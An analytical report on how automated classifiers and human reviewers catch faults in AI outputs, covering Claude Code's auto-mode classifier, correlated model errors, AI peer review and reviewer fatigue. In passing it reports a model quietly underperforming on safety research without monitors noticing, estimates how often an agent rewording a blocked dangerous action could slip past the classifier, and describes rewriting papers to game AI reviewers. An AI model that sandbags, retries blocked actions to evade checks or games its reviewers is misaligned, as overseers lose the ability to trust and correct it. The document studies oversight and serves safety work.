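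### Can models pick what matters?

The mathematician Terence Tao warns that proofs may start to arrive faster than people can review them, and he expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A model that could decide this well would save people a lot of reading.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Models had to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

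The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even the 60% might be partly luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

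Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three correct answers.

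Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time on pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Haste may partly explain this. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

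Where researchers reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The samples were small, but a team choosing which novel outputs to pursue could reasonably have two people discuss them and rely mainly on their strong preferences.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to the best research. *TastyBench* used later events instead, asking models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the test's creators suspect citation speed is a poor measure of a paper's worth. The October release could support a better test. Mathematicians and models could rank the 372 results now, and in a few years others could compare those rankings with the results people had built on.

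## What automated reviewers filter and what they miss

Most automated reviewers, the programs and AI models that judge outputs before or instead of a person, decide whether an output is faulty or dangerous, as the AI review step in Meta's RADAR does. This is a narrower task than predicting which research will matter, which is unusually hard for a model. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of faulty outputs it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags or blocks.

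Teams often arrange these reviewers in a cascade. A cheap check covers every output, a more expensive one covers the outputs the first flags, and a person reads what remains. Suppose the online shop's agents make 1,000 changes a week, and a human reviewer who costs $150 an hour needs half an hour for each. Reviewing them all would cost $75,000. If a one-cent check flags 100 changes, and a 50-cent check of each of those leaves 20 for the human reviewer, the total is $1,560.

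When a second check receives only what the first one flags, a fault reaches the reviewer only if both flag it. If the first misses 5% of faults and the second misses 10% of those it receives, together they miss 14.5%. The second check can clear false alarms but can't catch faults the first one missed, so it makes sense to set the first check to flag too much.

### Auto mode's two stages

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade with published error rates. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many people therefore now rely on the classifier without having chosen it.

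In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision by arguing that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. When Anthropic included all this material, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

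Withholding information from the classifier also limits what it can check. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

In the first stage, the classifier is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with an instruction to reason carefully. This takes more computation, but only flagged actions reach the second stage. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

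| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions the first stage had correctly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared code history.

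The 17% amounts to nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. But misses were bound to rise, because a second stage that receives only flagged actions can't catch what the first stage missed.

The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, just as a test that uses only the cancers radiologists found leaves out interval cancers. If the classifier and the employees tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher than the test shows.

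### Three blocks in ten

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 19 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 1 | 3 |
| Sound actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 2% | 29% |

With both stages, only about three blocks in ten are correct, because there are 499 sound actions for every dangerous one. If 200 of the actions were dangerous, 81% of blocks would be correct, and if only two were, 4% would be. So when an agent improves and attempts fewer dangerous actions, a larger share of the blocks will be false alarms, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

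The number of blocks is no better a measure of the classifier. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is effective. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 sound actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

In the example, the second stage prevents about 808 false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions. With the first stage alone, an agent doing entirely sound work would reach its twentieth block after about 235 actions, and users would then face the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to remove. But a missed action could destroy a database, while a false alarm usually leads to one retry, so a team building its own cascade could use only the first stage on live systems and both stages elsewhere.

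An action has a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous before the classifier checks it, and about a 1 in 2,900 chance if it passes. If the action could cause a $500,000 loss, its expected loss falls from $1,000 to about $170, which may still justify a few minutes of human review. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What changed by August

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and rules on where confidential data may go. It also created a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even at the user's request.

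Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%. In a separate experiment, which also tested people, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't publish a new false alarm rate with these results, so outsiders can't tell how many more acceptable actions the classifier now blocks.

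Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without such safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. A filter's effect was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

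### When two checks make the same mistake

A team might add a second AI reviewer and stop an output if either one flags it. A fault then gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two automated reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

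The model checking an output can also have the same blind spot as the model that wrote it. The agent that wrote the shop's refund fix lacked the information that customers return single items from an order. A second copy of the same model, given the same 120 lines of code, would have no more reason to account for single-item returns.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or architecture. A team that upgrades its checker will probably have fewer misses overall, but more of the remaining ones may coincide with the writer's mistakes.

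*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Putting 0.77 straight into the formula would be wrong, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who rightly called it unlikely has an error in the same direction.

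A better measure for review is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong, compared with chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to assess whether the second model exposes the first one's errors.

Some errors that automated reviewers appear to share may be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a specialised judging model and general language models often made errors on the same items. But on the datasets where several people had rated each item, the raters had been unanimous on only 10 of the 72 errors examined. On many of the others, the models may have matched one side of a real disagreement among the raters.

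Agreement between models is weak evidence that an output is right. In a test of AI code review, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) had a second model recheck 40 judgements, and it agreed with all of them. The paper says this doesn't rule out a shared error. Even without shared errors, a sample of 40 with no disagreements is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

### Voting, pooling and omissions

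Two studies seem to disagree about whether consulting more models helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

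Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together all the systems caught 93.

The difference is in how the studies combined the models. In a vote, one model that is right loses to fourteen that are wrong, whereas Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. Pooling the systems' findings suits a team that can follow up every flag, but it also combines their false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments that matched no planted error were valid.

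Pooling also doesn't remove shared blind spots. If the eleven listed systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500. Instead, they all missed seven out of 100, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with details of the plan they had registered in advance. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but no system raised that question.

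Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to know what should be there. Low effort by a model may be hard to catch for the same reason. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed cases where a model did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

A team can make a checker less likely to miss the same errors as the writer by giving it information or tools the writer didn't use. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of numerical errors when it only read the paper with detailed instructions, and 91% when it could also run code.

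The version with tools could also download the papers that each article cited, but it never did, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, always fetches the cited papers and caught 47%. On machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already, fetching the cited papers gave no clear advantage. Teams should make important checks compulsory, because an agent may not use a tool even when it has one.

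The choice of model made an even larger difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false far more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning for the leading systems.

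### Can AI reviews replace human ones?

King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) makes the best case for replacing human reviewers. They collected 134 human reviews of 124 unpublished papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve their drafts. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

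Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the paper and the instructions given to human reviewers. In the other, it had a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it regardless of which review came first (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

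King and Worthington found that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area they compared, such as methods and framing. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. Because an AI judge may favour AI writing, three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, or rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

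In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) objects that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the criteria for comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The editors' 30 judgements also covered only ten pairs of reviews. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but fixing these problems probably wouldn't reverse such a wide margin.

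A bigger limitation for triage is that King and Worthington measured which review was better, and the better review can still miss a serious fault. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the experts, caught only 52 of Litvak's 100 planted errors. Human reviewers might have caught fewer, but Litvak didn't test any. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked expert scientists to judge every point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington cite two other recent studies, one favouring human reviewers over ChatGPT and the other favouring three AI models over human reviewers. Differences between the models probably explain some of this variation.

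### Writing for the reviewer

An AI reviewer that gives good advice may still be easy to fool. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite 60 conference papers using their AI reviews but no new experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting mostly changed the style, adding words such as "robust" and "consistent". Some of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results didn't support.

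Baumann and colleagues argue that AI review is more vulnerable than human review because AI reviewers share weaknesses. Learning to please one human reviewer helps an author little with the next, but the same rewriting worked on all three AI reviewers they tested. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores.

They also found that human scores predicted a conference's decisions better than AI scores did, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. This is weaker evidence, because the decision-makers could see the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

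Newer models may be harder to fool. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), some rhetorical changes raised the scores that several smaller models gave by about a point, while scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly changed little or fell.

These results don't contradict King and Worthington's. King and Worthington compared the quality of advice given to rapidPeer authors, who wanted that advice and had no reason to write for an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues tested scores that authors would benefit from raising. An AI review can be better than a human one at telling an author what to fix and still be unsafe as the only check before publication.

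An AI agent whose work must pass an automated reviewer is in a similar position to an author seeking publication, especially if it can try again after a rejection. If an agent keeps rewording the same dangerous action, and each version has an independent 17% chance of getting past the auto mode classifier, there is a 43% chance that one gets through before the agent is blocked three times in a row and a person is brought in. The real figure should be lower, because Claude is instructed to find a safer approach instead, and a classifier that blocks one version will often block the next. When the stakes are high, a team can reduce the chance further by sending the action to a person after the first block.

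## How human reviewers perform as volume rises

Sending a blocked action to a person reduces risk only if that person examines it. Anthropic has tested how often people do so when the requests keep coming.

### 143 out of 1,053

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

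The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

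The testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain much of that decline, but it can't explain why 83% of the early commands got through. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

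A test environment probably makes people less careful, because they have nothing of their own to lose. But someone with a deadline and hundreds of requests a day might do even worse than the testers. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people are reliably good at catching them. It also gives no false alarm rate, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

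Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also claimed that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. An outside group should repeat the test using commands it chooses. But people working on their own code would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier, so the finding that the classifier outperforms people is more reliable than the exact percentages.

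People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the overreach and an automated reviewer blocked roughly 54%, a gap that could easily be chance with about 38 people in each group. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to answer, supervising was their whole task, and they had just practised on examples. They also had frequent reason to say no, because more than a third of the actions were overreach.

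Many requests from coding agents are hard to judge even for someone who is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Of the 290 incident reports examined in the paper, 31 involved requests that didn't show users what would happen. In 80 reports, users had told the agent to stop asking.

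As the number of permission requests grows, some people read each one less carefully and others turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

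### Approving more and commenting less

A single session can't show how reviewers change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. Their 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

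| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. The remaining reviews neither approved the change nor formally asked for a revision.

Comparing the first and last tenths probably exaggerates the trend. Half of the reviewers had about 17 reviews or fewer, so a tenth was only one or two reviews. If people often comment on a pull request before approving it, their first recorded review will tend to be a comment and their last an approval, even if their standards never change. Splitting each person's reviews into halves reduces this problem and gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

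Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review, since the typical wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have habituated, looking less closely after many uneventful approvals.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if trust alone had grown, people would have approved more while inspecting the code just as thoroughly. But a reviewer who inspects better code just as thoroughly will find less to comment on, so both explanations predict fewer comments.

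For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time when an agent had written the code and 37.8% when a person had. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents' code. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

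This still doesn't separate habituation from better AI code, since the main agents all received updates during 2025. The mix of work may also have changed. If developers started giving agents the easy changes and keeping the hard ones, approval would rise for agents' changes and fall for those written by people.

Approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which suggests that the updates weren't the main cause. But experienced reviewers may also receive better pull requests, because someone who has worked with an agent for months knows which tasks it does well and how to describe them.

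The evidence lacks a measure of code quality. If the share of approved changes with faults rose over time, that would point to habituation or overload, while a steady or falling share would suggest that the extra trust was justified. The pattern on GitHub may also not hold in companies, since reviewers at the companies in Chen and Stratton's data wrote more comments per change after agents were adopted.

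In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reported another analysis of the same reviews. The comments showed no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or practical suggestions, although the researchers had expected the language to deteriorate before approval rose. The average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions.

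So people commented less often, but their comments were as detailed as before. This pattern could arise if reviewers read some changes properly and approved others with little scrutiny, or if they found less to criticise. The follow-up also describes the rise in approval as small. Approval rates rose by an average of 6 percentage points, but the change for individual reviewers varied around that average by about 25 points. The follow-up has no fault counts either, and it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same reviews.

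### Watching instead of approving

People who approve more may be supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

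This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but without approvals they can only interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These users still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

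The data compares accounts with different amounts of use rather than following the same people over time. The users had all signed up within the previous five months, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

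### Four shortcuts

Developers' own accounts give little sign of active monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They usually gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards, using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
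- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

The online shop's refund fix could get past all four. Its plan would be to stop a second refund on the same order, and the code does that. Its tests pass, and its summary looks sensible. A reviewer who doesn't know that customers return items separately has no reason to object.

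Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This informal triage makes sense as long as nobody later puts the prototype into production without reading its code.

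Some shortcuts are also safer than others. One developer suggested that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. For the refund fix, that would work only if someone thought to test two returns from one order, but checking a list of tests for gaps is quicker than checking thousands of lines of code. Another developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but such agreement is less reassuring than it seems because AI models often make the same mistakes.

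When an agent fixes one problem, it may change other parts of the code, so the developers felt they had to reread everything after each correction. Two rounds of corrections can therefore triple the reading, and the third reading is probably the least careful.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company, and all 17 used agents frequently. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. Longer tasks leave more to check at the end, so developers are probably more tempted to take shortcuts now.

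### Why people miss rare faults

In 1948, Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a lapse psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In such experiments the signal appears briefly and then disappears, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An agent's scrolling log is more like the brief signals, while a pull request is more like the medical image.

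People also miss things more often when they are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. Some of the difference may be because people are more alert in a special session.

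Signal detection theory explains how reviewers can miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, without any loss of skill. In this theory, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than sound ones. The reviewer must choose a cut-off and object only to outputs above it. People raise the cut-off when faults are rare, which causes more misses but fewer false alarms.

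Suppose that sound outputs have an average suspicion of 0 and faulty ones an average of d, and that both vary around their averages by a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off that minimises the total harm from errors is

d/2 + (1/d) ln((1 − p) / (pR))

where p is the share of outputs that are faulty and R is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If d is 2 and the reviewer treats both errors as equally bad, so that R is 1, the results are:

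| Share of outputs that are faulty | Best cut-off | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling sound outputs from faulty ones in every row. In the last row, the cut-off that gives the fewest total errors misses 90% of the faults. That is a terrible policy if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad (R = 99), the best cut-off for that row returns to 1.0 and the miss rate to 16%. But reviewers may learn the wrong R at work, because colleagues complain about a needless objection the same day, while someone who approves a faulty output may never hear about it.

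Real searchers usually shift in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people detect fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. They also look at fewer objects before giving up. Similarly, even a very suspicious reviewer who opens only three of the nine files in a change will miss any fault in the other six.

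A second reviewer may not help if both tend to make the same mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

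These findings come mostly from people searching images. Reviewing code takes longer and requires more reasoning, so the miss rates shouldn't be applied to it directly. But the findings would predict the direction of the gap between Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command in a whole session, and Yan's participants, who faced seven in 18 actions.

### Does triage make reviewers more alert?

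If people miss rare faults because they are rare, good triage should help by making faults more common in what they review. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists found cancer in about 0.6% of the first 40,000 women in the AI group. They found it in about 7% of the women with the highest score, so they had much more reason to expect cancer when reading those mammograms.

Software triage still needs to improve. Even with Meta's best 2024 model, only about one in 140 of the riskiest tenth of changes caused an incident, so a long run of flagged changes may contain nothing serious. Reviewing is less monotonous than this suggests, because reviewers also find many faults that would never become incidents.

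*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues found a similar effect in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When 50% of the images that came with feedback were cancerous, rather than 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. The mix of cases reviewers have recently seen can therefore affect how many problems they catch.

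The closest test of triage had a different result. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. An AI model had passed these images on to people instead of classifying them. In the group where smooth galaxies made up 10% of the images, people classified 79% of them correctly. This fell to 72% in the group where they made up 50%, and to 62% where they made up 90%. If the same pattern held for faults in AI outputs, reviewers would be more likely to miss each fault when their queue was full of them.

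Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a balanced mixture. After giving the same answer many times in a row, the participants began to doubt themselves and switched, often wrongly. Nobody had told them what mixture to expect or whether their answers were right. The students who searched for cancerous cells did know the proportion in advance, and they missed more when cancer was rare. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a team could easily tell reviewers roughly what share of the flagged outputs has turned out to be faulty.

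No published trial seems to have given some reviewers a triaged queue and others an ordinary one, with the same faults in both, and compared how many they caught. The MASAI mammography trial comes closest, but its radiologists could see the AI's scores and its marks on the images, so nobody can tell how much the higher share of cancers in the queue contributed to detection.

Triage also leaves fewer problems to find in the outputs it doesn't flag. Radiologists found almost no cancers among MASAI's low-scoring mammograms, for example. A reviewer who knows that nearly all of these outputs are sound has good reason to skim them. If triage does make people more alert to flagged outputs, it may make them less alert to the rest, and a quick look at low-risk outputs may then catch very little.

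### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, more pessimistically, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that when a machine does most of the work, its operators get less practice, yet they must take over in the rare and difficult cases where it fails. A developer whose agent writes the code loses practice at writing it, and so gradually gets worse at judging the agent's work.

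Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the models, because companies often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and a company treats those approvals as a sign of quality, its next model may produce more work of that kind, which would make careful review even harder. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

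Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for someone to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that the person must keep track of. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That may be right, but their evidence for lasting damage to reviewers is thin. It includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help.

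A more serious objection is that much of this evidence concerns people who hand work over to AI rather than people who review it. Someone who reads code closely and works out why it fails is practising the skill that review needs. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it could be tiredness that disappears by the next morning. To show that oversight itself does lasting harm, researchers would have to test the same reviewers over months and compare them with people who did other work.

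Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely read them in depth, and that a better interface alone can't fully prevent the fatigue of approving requests through a long session. They add that nobody has shown that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that current regulations require oversight anyway.

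The 1,053-person experiment supports a narrower version of that last objection. A classifier already judges routine permission requests better than the participants did, so letting it decide them would spare reviewers a lot of tedious clicking. But the cases left for reviewers would be rarer and harder, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and moving reviewers between tasks. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI-written changes. But a newly rotated reviewer doesn't know the code, and only someone who does can see the refund fault. Shorter sessions would let the person who knows the code keep reviewing it. Nobody has tested whether a break restores the attention that Anthropic's testers lost after 50 requests, but a team could find out by comparing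 what its reviewers catch before and after a break.

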